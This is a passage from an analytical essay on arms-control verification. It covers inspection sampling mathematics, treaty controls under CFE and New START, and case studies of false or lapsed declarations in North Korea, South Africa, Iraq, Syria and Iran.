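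This seems plausible for a large breach, since dozens of extra missiles would need launchers, crews and maintenance. For a few missiles, the notice is a much weaker control than inspectors at the gate. It helps satellites confirm an announced exit, but a government hiding a missile would send no notice and could move it when no satellite was overhead. Gaps in the serial numbers might reveal the missile if the factory numbered its products in order. However, the treaty required only that no number be repeated, so the owner could use a numbering scheme in which a gap was not evidence of a hidden missile.

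When a weapon is removed from the register, its owner might keep it while claiming to have destroyed it, or show inspectors the same wreck twice. The CFE Treaty faced this problem on a large scale, as its members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 tanks, guns and other items by late 1995. They did this at declared sites and could not refuse inspectors entry. Before the work began, inspectors could record each item's factory serial number or put a special mark on it. Afterwards they looked for the same numbers or marks on the remains. The owner had to keep the remains for at least three days after the announced period of work ended, unless inspectors finished with them sooner. To pass off an old wreck as a tank from its active forces, a state would have needed the right number on the wreck.

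Fetter and Garwin considered painted or stamped serial numbers poor tags because owners could copy them. Copying was less of a problem here, because inspectors saw the tank whole and then in pieces soon afterward. They could also rely on their own marks if they did not trust the owner's numbers.

New START's controls on removing missiles from the register were somewhat looser. Each year the owner had to gather at least half of the solid-fuelled missiles it eliminated into batches, so that the other side could examine them in two visits. Inspectors could also visit the rest, but they had only eight Type Two inspections a year in total. For these missiles, the other side would have had to rely mainly on satellite images, which can show that a missile casing is in two pieces but not the serial number on it.

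### How many entries to check

Controls on entry and exit keep the total correct. Inspectors usually examine a random sample to check that the remaining entries are still accurate, and they can calculate how large the sample needs to be.

Let *N* be the number of entries on the register and *d* the number that are false, for example because the missile is somewhere else or carries more warheads than declared. Inspectors check *n* entries at random. The chance that any one false entry is outside the sample is 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance that all *d* of them are outside it is about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. Suppose the inspectors are willing to accept a probability *b* of missing every false entry. Setting (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives

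*n* = *N* × (1 − *b*^(1/*d*)),

where *b*^(1/*d*) is the *d*th root of *b*. The result is slightly larger than necessary, because the calculation treats the false entries as independent of each other. In fact, if one of them is outside the sample, each of the others is slightly more likely to be in it.

If a register has 1,000 entries, ten of them false, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, then *b*, the chance of missing all ten, is 0.05. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, so they need to check 1,000 × (1 − 0.741), or about 259 entries.

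| Entries on the register | False entries | Entries to check for a 95% chance | Share of the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 259 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 299 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 25,900 | 26% |

In the first two registers, 1% of the entries are false. The second register is 100 times as long as the first, but inspectors need to check only 40 more entries. The third register is as long as the second but has only ten false entries, so inspectors need a sample almost 90 times as large as they do for the second.

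The inspectors' workload therefore depends mainly on the smallest violation the governments want to catch, which is a political and military judgement. A government that could tolerate 1,000 false entries in 100,000 needs a few hundred checks, while one worried about ten false entries needs tens of thousands of checks. If a single false entry would matter, as it might under a ban, *d* is 1 and the inspectors have to check 95% of the list.

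The warhead counts under New START were a very small sample. Suppose a side has 400 deployed missiles, and inspectors use each of the year's ten Type One visits to count the warheads on one missile chosen at random. If 100 of the missiles carry more warheads than declared, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten do, the chance is about 23%. If ten missiles were overloaded throughout nine years, the chance would rise to about 90%. Ten counts a year were enough to discourage a large, lasting violation, but inspectors would probably have missed a small or brief one.

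### What the calculation assumes

The calculation works only if the inspectors choose the sample, and choose it at random. If the host picks the missiles, it can show 259 that match their entries and hide the ten that do not. If the choice is random, the host cannot predict which entries are safe to falsify. Inspectors may do better by going straight to a suspicious base, but only if their intelligence is right.

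In practice, inspectors choose a base and then look at the missiles there, which makes false entries harder to find if they are all in one place. Suppose the 1,000 missiles are split evenly among 20 bases. Inspectors who check all 50 missiles at each of five bases will have examined 250, almost the number the formula requires. But if all ten false entries are at one base, the inspectors have only a 25% chance of visiting it. Checking 13 missiles at every base would work much better, but would take four times as many trips.

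The calculation also assumes that notice is short and that nothing moves during the inspection. With a few days' warning, a host with ten missiles missing at one base could bring in ten from another. This is one reason New START's team leaders named the site only after landing. The identifiers also helped, because a missile brought in from another base would have the wrong number. If the register gave only totals, the borrowed missiles would make the count match.

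Finally, inspectors need a reliable way to tell whether an entry is true. If their test recognises a false entry only 80% of the time, they need 259/0.8, or about 324 checks, to have the same 95% chance of finding one. If it does so only 20% of the time, even checking all 1,000 entries would give them only an 89% chance of finding at least one of the ten false ones. A test that wrongly rejects 1% of true entries would also produce about three false alarms in a sample of 299, and the governments would have to investigate each one.

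Even if all these conditions hold, sampling from the register can show only whether the listed entries are correct, because a missile that the owner never listed cannot be chosen. To look for some omissions, New START's inspectors could also search depots and the maintenance areas of missile bases for undeclared missiles, and return to sites that the owner had taken off the register to check that it was not using them again. But the owner had declared all of these places at some point.

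## Searching for what was never declared

To find a weapon that its owner never listed, inspectors need evidence from outside the register and a place to search. International inspectors have faced this problem in four countries since 1991. North Korea, Iraq and Syria gave them false declarations. South Africa's declaration was probably true, but inspectors took about two years to accept it.

### North Korea's 90 grams

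North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. In May of that year it declared about 90 grams of plutonium to the IAEA, roughly 1% of a significant quantity. It claimed to have separated all of it in a single run in March 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

Weighing the 90 grams could not show whether there had been more. Instead, inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant and sent the samples to laboratories, which could work out when the plutonium had been separated. One form of the metal, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so it starts to build up again from zero. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

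2^(*t*/14.3) − 1,

or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea's account was true, every sample from the summer of 1992 should have had a ratio of between 11% and 12%. The results instead pointed to separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the plant's waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, although waste and product from the same run should match. There had to be other plutonium somewhere, but the IAEA could not tell whether it was a matter of grams or kilograms.

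American satellite images showed two undeclared sites near the plant that looked like nuclear waste stores and that North Korea had tried to disguise. Samples from them might have shown how much fuel the plant had processed. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection. Its agreements had long allowed such visits to undeclared sites in principle. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty, and in April the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council, 11 months after the declaration.

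The IAEA had a second chance to settle the question in 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. North Korea said they were the original rods from 1986. If it had secretly replaced many of them during a long shutdown in 1989, the replacements would show about five years of use instead of eight. The IAEA asked to set aside about 300 rods from chosen positions in the core. The operators refused and mixed the rods as they removed them, so nobody could tell afterwards where each had been.

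American intelligence agencies estimated that North Korea might have had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but outsiders never confirmed a figure. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records. Talks on checking them broke down that December, largely because North Korea would not agree in writing to let inspectors take samples.

### South Africa's operating records

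South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October. The declaration included a stock of highly enriched uranium, with no explanation of why the country had made it. Many governments suspected a weapons programme, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete.

The uranium came from a pilot enrichment plant that had closed in 1990. The plant separated natural uranium, which is about 0.7% uranium-235, into a small amount of enriched uranium and a large amount of depleted waste. When inspectors drew up a material balance for the plant, they found less uranium-235 than they expected, which could have meant South Africa was hiding some of the enriched uranium.

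It could also have meant that the waste figures were wrong. If a plant left 350 tonnes of depleted uranium and staff overestimated its uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points, the waste would contain 35 kg less than the books show, which is more than a significant quantity. Nobody in the 1970s had measured the waste with later inspectors in mind.

South Africa let the inspectors go beyond the material accounts. They read the plant's daily operating records and talked to the people who had run it. The plant had often worked badly, and an accident had stopped it for almost two years starting in 1979. The inspectors could use this information to estimate how much enriched uranium the plant could have made over its lifetime.

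In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. Its 1991 declaration had listed the material without mentioning the bombs. The government had destroyed most of the weapon designs but kept the uranium records. Inspectors could now check the accounts by auditing the records of uranium sent to the state arms company and returned from the dismantled bombs. They also visited the building where technicians had assembled the weapons and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari unusable.

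Later in 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared, given the normal uncertainties of such data. Those uncertainties were large compared with the roughly 55 kg of highly enriched uranium needed for one bomb of the South African design, so the agency's confidence depended a good deal on the government's behaviour. If the government had been hostile, inspectors with the same figures would have had reason to keep looking. But South Africa had promised access to any relevant place and kept that promise, and its records, its buildings and the accounts of former staff were consistent with one another.

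### Iraq's 819 missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA. In its first declaration, in April 1991, Iraq listed chemical weapons and about 50 of the banned missiles, but denied having a biological weapons programme or any prohibited nuclear activity.

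UNSCOM had an unusually good starting point for the missiles, because most of them were Scuds from the Soviet Union. The supplier's records gave the serial numbers and the number delivered, 819, so the inspectors knew the total even if Iraq's list was incomplete. They still had to find out what had happened to each missile.

In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had hidden 85 more Soviet missiles and then secretly destroyed them in 1991. It had made no proper record of the destruction, so UNSCOM's teams dug up the wreckage and looked for engines and other parts with numbers on them. By the time inspections ended in 1998, they had identified the remains of 83 of the 85. Including the other losses, they had accounted for 817 missiles.

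| What happened to the missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 |
| Launches in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 |
| Tests and development work | 69 |
| Launches in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 |
| Destruction under UN supervision, July 1991 | 48 |
| Secret destruction by Iraq, 1991 | 85 |
| Total | 819 |

The evidence was stronger for some lines than for others. Inspectors could examine pieces of the missiles that Iraq had blown up in 1991, but they relied mostly on Iraqi military records for the 516 launches against Iran, and compared those records with what other governments knew. UNSCOM also failed to account for some warheads, propellant and seven missiles that Iraq claimed to have built itself. No foreign supplier could provide serial numbers for those seven missiles.

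There was no delivery list for the biological programme either, but trade records exposed it. Suppliers told UNSCOM that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed less than a fifth of a tonne a year, and Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

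That August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government evidently expected him to talk. It led inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found boxes of documents totalling more than half a million pages, and blamed him for hiding them. It then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered all the banned weapons destroyed. The documents and admissions showed how much Iraq had lied about, which made it harder to believe the part of his account that was true.

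The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. After the 2003 invasion, with the country under occupation, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the sites and questioned the scientists. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological ones by about 1992, and had kept no Scuds. Iraqi scientists explained one long-standing gap by saying that they had poured anthrax onto the ground near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened to tell anyone.

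Much of what UNSCOM could not account for in the 1990s no longer existed. Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret to avoid admitting that it had them, and later had no witnesses or paperwork that anyone would accept. The treaties between the United States and Russia avoided this problem by making the owner announce each destruction and leave the remains on view. Iraq's accounts also missed weapons that still existed. Between 2004 and 2011, troops in Iraq came across about 5,000 chemical shells, rockets and bombs from before 1991. Most were corroded, and the Iraqi army had probably lost track of many of them.

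### Syria's missing sites

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. By joining, President Bashar al-Assad's government averted American air strikes. It declared 27 production facilities and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international mission shipped out in 2014. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have confirmed that all the declared chemicals and facilities were destroyed.

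The OPCW counts 26 declared locations in Syria. Associated Press (2026) dates that figure to 2013, but inspectors that autumn had a list of 23 sites, so Syria probably added some later. Syria amended its declaration many times, usually after inspectors pointed out a problem.

From 2014 the inspectors kept a list of gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration, which grew to 26 "outstanding issues". Some involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. According to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020), the OPCW had published 86 monthly reports and held more than 20 meetings with Syrian officials by November 2020 without settling them. The 152nd report, in May 2026, still listed 19 of the 26 as open. Samples, interviews and paperwork showed that the declaration was wrong, but they did not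 lead inspectors to the weapons, because the government that wrote the declaration also controlled the roads, the buildings and the witnesses.

That government fell in December 2024. Its successor invited the inspectors back, and they began visiting new places in March 2025. They now had information pointing to more than 100 locations beyond the 26. The OPCW reported that by May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and found at least four that Syria might have to declare. At one location, samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. If the other locations were similar, perhaps 20 of the 100 would belong on the register, but this is a rough estimate because inspectors began with places that looked important and were safe enough to reach.

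The largest find came that same month, when a team visited several undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, the rights campaigner Abdulghany puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and says the team also found hexamine, an additive that investigators had earlier linked to the government's sarin. He also writes that the OPCW confirmed a deliberate fraud, but its May report concludes only that the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". Even so, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for leaving out the bombs. Sampson (2026), in *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*, reports that the bombs were of the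 same type as those used in chemical attacks in 2017.

The new finds then went through the ordinary steps of a register. In June 2026, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, the empty munitions and two storage sites. In August, inspectors found that the stored items matched the amended list. They then watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under verification in Syria since 2014. *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting in September, records these steps. The bombs were empty, so destroying them removed little immediate danger, but they were evidence of what the old government had kept.

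The search was still going on that November. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes the organisation's head as announcing that a team had just identified more equipment that was probably part of the programme. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification. Both articles come from Syria's state news agency, and the first mentions the 42 bombs but no missile.

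In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) announced that it was reassessing the whole programme and making a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions. The inventory may never be complete. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration was possible. The new government did not write the old declaration and has to piece the programme together from papers and former staff, much as the inspectors do. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the government had handed over more than 60,000 pages by June and more than 100,000 by November. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, which may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. The Syrian army also opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Syria had already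 told the OPCW about them.

### Wider declarations after Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check its reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the centre. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement that a state can add to its existing one with the agency. One way it addresses completeness is by making the state declare much more, including activities that involve no nuclear material. The list covers uranium mines, research on enrichment and reprocessing, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. A state hiding an enrichment plant would therefore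 also have to hide or explain the research and the factory that makes the centrifuge parts.

The Protocol also gives inspectors access to more places. They can visit any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. At other places they can take samples to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The state may protect commercial and military secrets by covering equipment or limiting where inspectors go, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question. Inspectors cannot go anywhere they like without giving a reason, and the size and secrecy of a military base are not enough to justify a visit.

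More than 140 states have brought a Protocol into force. If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material or activities in one of these states over several years, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. This conclusion is the closest the agency comes to certifying that a register is complete, and the agency must renew it every year. But the Protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline to sign it or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

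### Traces outside the books

The extra declarations are useful mainly because inspectors can compare them with evidence that the state did not supply. In enrichment plants, that evidence is often uranium dust. Particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across escape from the equipment and stick to walls and clothing, and ordinary cleaning rarely removes them all. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium only to 5%, even a single particle enriched to 60% contradicts the declaration.

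But a particle does not show how much uranium there was or who enriched it. It might have arrived on second-hand equipment from another country. So a positive sample usually leads to an investigation, and inspectors then have to check the state's explanation too. A clean sample is only weak evidence that no enrichment took place, since the inspectors may have wiped the wrong room.

Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to look. Analysts check for new fences, power lines, cooling equipment or digging, and they can go back through old images to see when a building went up or when someone buried it. They identified the two suspected waste stores at Yongbyon this way. Images are less useful for finding small workshops, and a warehouse full of empty chemical bombs looks like any other warehouse from above.

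With trade data, inspectors work in the opposite direction, from the suppliers to the hidden activity. Exporters' records revealed Iraq's growth medium and were UNSCOM's source for the figure of 819 missiles. This method helps most when there are few suppliers and they are willing to share their records. It does not help with things a country makes itself from ordinary materials.

For plutonium, the reactor itself may hold the best record. In 1993 Fetter proposed a method he called nuclear archaeology. Some reactors, including the one at Yongbyon, are built around blocks of graphite that stay in place for the reactor's whole life. The graphite contains tiny impurities, and the neutrons that make plutonium in the fuel also change the isotopes of those impurities. If an isotope absorbs neutrons with probability *σ* per unit of exposure, the fraction left after a total exposure *Φ* is

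e^(−*σΦ*).

Measuring that fraction gives *Φ*. Inspectors can combine samples from many points in the graphite with a computer model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has ever made. The owner can falsify the logbooks or mix up the fuel rods, but altering the graphite throughout the core would be very hard.

The estimate might be wrong by a few per cent. For a small reactor that has made 40 kg, a 5% error is 2 kg, well below a significant quantity. For a country that has made 100 tonnes, the same error is 5 tonnes, or more than 600 significant quantities. The method is therefore much better suited to a new or small programme than to the American or Russian one. It also shows only how much plutonium there should be, so inspectors would still have to find it.

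### What a false declaration is worth

A pessimist could conclude from these cases that a government determined to cheat will do so, and that a register only helps it hide the cheating. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) come close to this view in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. They studied Iraq, North Korea, Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after 1919, and a radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in breach of a 1972 treaty on missile defence. Neither the agreements nor the threat of punishment prevented any of the violations, and only the radar dispute ended both peacefully and successfully. They conclude that deterring a determined violator is difficult and "perhaps nearly impossible".

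Koch and colleagues chose four known violations, so it is unsurprising that deterrence had failed in all of them. They acknowledge this, and reply that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. The radar case is more telling, because the Soviet Union expected the Americans to notice the huge radar and to respond in a way it could live with. No improvement in the register would have changed that calculation. In Koch and colleagues' account, Iraq and North Korea likewise had more at stake in cheating than most other governments had in stopping them.

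The record on detection is better than the pessimistic reading suggests. North Korea declared that it had separated 90 grams of plutonium in one run in one month, and inspectors showed in less than a year that this was false. A vaguer declaration would have been harder to disprove. In Iraq, UNSCOM compared a supplier's list with wreckage and accounted for 817 of 819 missiles, even though the government obstructed it for years. Syria's old declaration was useless as an inventory, but it showed inspectors what to ask about. When they finally got access, they already had a list of 19 unresolved problems and a good idea of which places to visit first.

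But a contradiction does not show where the missing items are or how many there are, and it does not give anyone the power to look for them. After inspectors exposed North Korea's lie, it could still keep its secret by refusing them entry. In Syria, getting access took a change of government. The two readings are therefore partly about different things. Specific declarations made lies easier to detect, but violators could often tolerate being caught.

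Iraq also shows a danger in the more hopeful reading. Once inspectors have disproved several of a government's claims, they have good reason to distrust the rest, and they can mistake a gap in the records for a hidden weapon. Koch and colleagues say the invasion resolved the dispute but caused enormous losses. By then the main disputed stocks had been gone for more than ten years.

A false register can also do some good directly, because a government that wants its declaration to look plausible has to give up some of what it actually has. Syria's 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in 2014, so Assad's forces could not use them in his remaining ten years in power. His forces still had enough sarin to attack Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

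## What happens to a register when access stops

When inspectors leave a country, their last figures are still correct for the day they checked them. But every month without access adds to the moves, losses and new production that they may not know about, so the register gradually becomes a record of what the country used to have.

Suppose inspectors have verified 300 missiles at ten bases, and the state's only factory can build two a month. After a year without visits or notifications, the state may have as many as 324 missiles, or fewer than 300 if it has scrapped some. After three years, the upper limit is 372. The inspectors also no longer know which base each missile is at. If they don't know how fast the factory works, or whether there is a second one, they can't calculate an upper limit.

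Nuclear inspectors use the term continuity of knowledge for an unbroken record of where declared items or material have been. They maintain it with visits, cameras and seals, and it saves them a great deal of work. If they weighed and sealed a cylinder of uranium in March and find the seal intact in June, they don't have to weigh it again. An intact seal can preserve continuity of knowledge through even a long absence, provided that nobody could have replaced it. If a camera is switched off for a month, though, inspectors can't later recover what it would have recorded.

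### Iran's centrifuge register, 2015–2022

In July 2015 Iran and six other countries agreed on a deal that limited how much uranium Iran could enrich and how many centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich it, Iran could use. To make a secret enrichment plant harder to build, the deal also extended the register to centrifuge parts. Iran gave the IAEA an initial inventory of its rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and its bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors, and then reported any changes. Inspectors could count and number the parts, and they monitored the equipment used to make them. A secret plant would therefore have needed rotors taken from the inventory or made in an undeclared workshop.

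Inspectors began verifying the nuclear deal's limits on Iran in January 2016. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments one at a time. In February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear plants under Iran's older safeguards agreement, but not the centrifuge workshops. That November, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, warned that inspectors had become less able to detect Iran moving assets to undeclared sites.

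In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water (used in some reactors) and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it.

The IAEA has no way to check how fast Iran's workshops make centrifuges. At a hypothetical rate of 200 a month, they could have made 10,400 between February 2021 and June 2025. If inspectors saw 9,000 new machines arrive at the declared plants over that time, another 1,400 could have gone elsewhere. Iran's declared plants had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades (groups of linked machines), or about 160 in each, so 1,400 would be enough for eight more cascades.

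By June 2025, some parts of Iran's register were therefore days old and others more than four years old.

| Subject | When the IAEA last verified it |
|---|---|
| Pilot enrichment plant at Natanz | 11 June 2025 |
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 |
| Main enrichment plant at Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Uranium stocks | 17 May 2025 |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |

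### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because Iran had for years failed to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but cancelled the visit when Israel began bombing Iran that day.

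The United States joined the attacks on Iran on 22 June, and they ended two days later. The attacks damaged seven declared facilities that contained nuclear material, including the three older enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

On the first day of the bombing, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material from an inspected facility. The IAEA has received no such declaration for the bombed sites, so it does not know whether Iran moved anything.

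The agency later estimated how much enriched uranium Iran had when the attacks began. It started from the stock on 17 May, used the results of its inspections up to 12 June, and filled the remaining gaps based on how the plants had operated in the past. Most of the uranium was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process.

| Level of enrichment | Uranium on 13 June 2025 (kg) | Change since 17 May (kg) |
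|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | +169.7 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | +515.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | −90.4 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | +32.3 |

The first three rows add up to 8,599.6 kg. The 440.9 kg in the last row contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, so the other 8 kg was an estimate even on the date the figure is for.

This last stock is also the easiest to move. Rauf (2025), who used to head verification policy at the IAEA, estimates in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that it would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres wide.

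### Partial access, then a second war

Iran still allowed some inspections after the first attacks. In September 2025 it signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo and promised a report on the damaged facilities and the material in them. In November the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for details of the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had nonetheless visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. But Iran had given them no access to the damaged facilities, where most of the enriched uranium had been, and no reports on them.

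The agency saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly driving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The drivers might have been repairing the entrance, blocking it against another attack or taking cylinders of uranium away. The IAEA asked to check the tunnels, but Iran did not let it in.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. Since then, its inspectors have visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian translation of the IAEA's November report, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June, and Donald Trump declared it dead on 8 July. Under the memorandum, Iran would have diluted its enriched uranium on site, with the IAEA watching, as part of a final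 agreement. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 still used the figures from 13 June 2025, 17 months earlier. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors could not verify the state or location of the 440.9 kg and did not know where the 8,599.6 kg was. Grossi wrote that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material.

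The new Isfahan plant had been on Iran's register since 12 June 2025, but according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran had told the agency that the plant had also been attacked. In February the IAEA had offered to look at the design in Tehran instead of at the site, but by November Iran had not shown it the plans.

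### What "cannot verify" means

Grossi's double negative is a statement about evidence. The uranium might still be in the tunnels, Iran might have moved some of it to a secret site, or the bombs might have destroyed or scattered part of it. Inspectors without access would have to report the same thing in all three cases. As Libnanews (2026) correctly says, the inability to verify is a deficiency of international control, not evidence of diversion.

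The indirect evidence suggests most of the uranium survived. Before the second war, Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the IAEA and Western governments believed the bulk of the 60% stock was intact. In March, Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount of it was in the Isfahan tunnels. This evidence does little to show whether Iran has diverted any, because an intact cylinder could still have been moved.

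The length of the gap also matters. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, and said that a check was overdue. After a gap of 17 months, the agency could no longer expect to detect a diversion in time for other governments to prevent a bomb.

### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran says that the attacks and the threat of more have made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied in February 2026 that Iran's obligations could not depend on the removal of threats. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports that at the November board meeting, the three countries called for an end to the attacks and threats, with credible assurances that they would not recur, before inspections fully resumed. Later that month, Iran's nuclear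 chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the agency could not demand access to bombed sites while refusing to condemn the bombing, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

Iran has also accused the inspectors of helping its enemies choose targets. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial that rejects Iran's case, reports that Iran's mission in Vienna said on 18 November that the information inspectors gather could be used to target Iranian facilities. According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, Iran has gone further and accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. When the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money might tempt inspectors to spy.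 Grossi answered that they would try to protect confidential information.

None of these reports contains evidence that an inspector passed target information to an attacker. The plants at Natanz and Fordow had been public knowledge for well over a decade, and both attackers had satellites and spies of their own. The timing helps explain Iran's suspicion, although it does not show that the board's finding or the IAEA's report caused the attacks. The first attack came a day after the board found Iran non-compliant, and the second came a day after a critical IAEA report.

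An accurate declaration, like the one asked of North Korea, could serve as a target list, so the worry behind the accusation is reasonable regardless of who supplied the targets in 2025. But a government that had diverted uranium could give the same reason for refusing. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany see the refusal as "stonewalling".

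### New START runs down

The pandemic stopped New START inspections in March 2020. The two sides kept exchanging notifications and half-yearly reports for almost three years before that exchange stopped too, so during that time the register was up to date but nobody was checking it on site.

In August 2022 Russia formally barred American inspectors from its bases, arguing that Western travel restrictions imposed after it invaded Ukraine prevented Russian inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones and now wanted to inspect those bases, an argument close to Iran's. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits and to keep giving notice of missile tests under an older agreement.

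The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld its half-yearly data in March 2023, and in June it stopped notifying Russia of the location and status of its missiles and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

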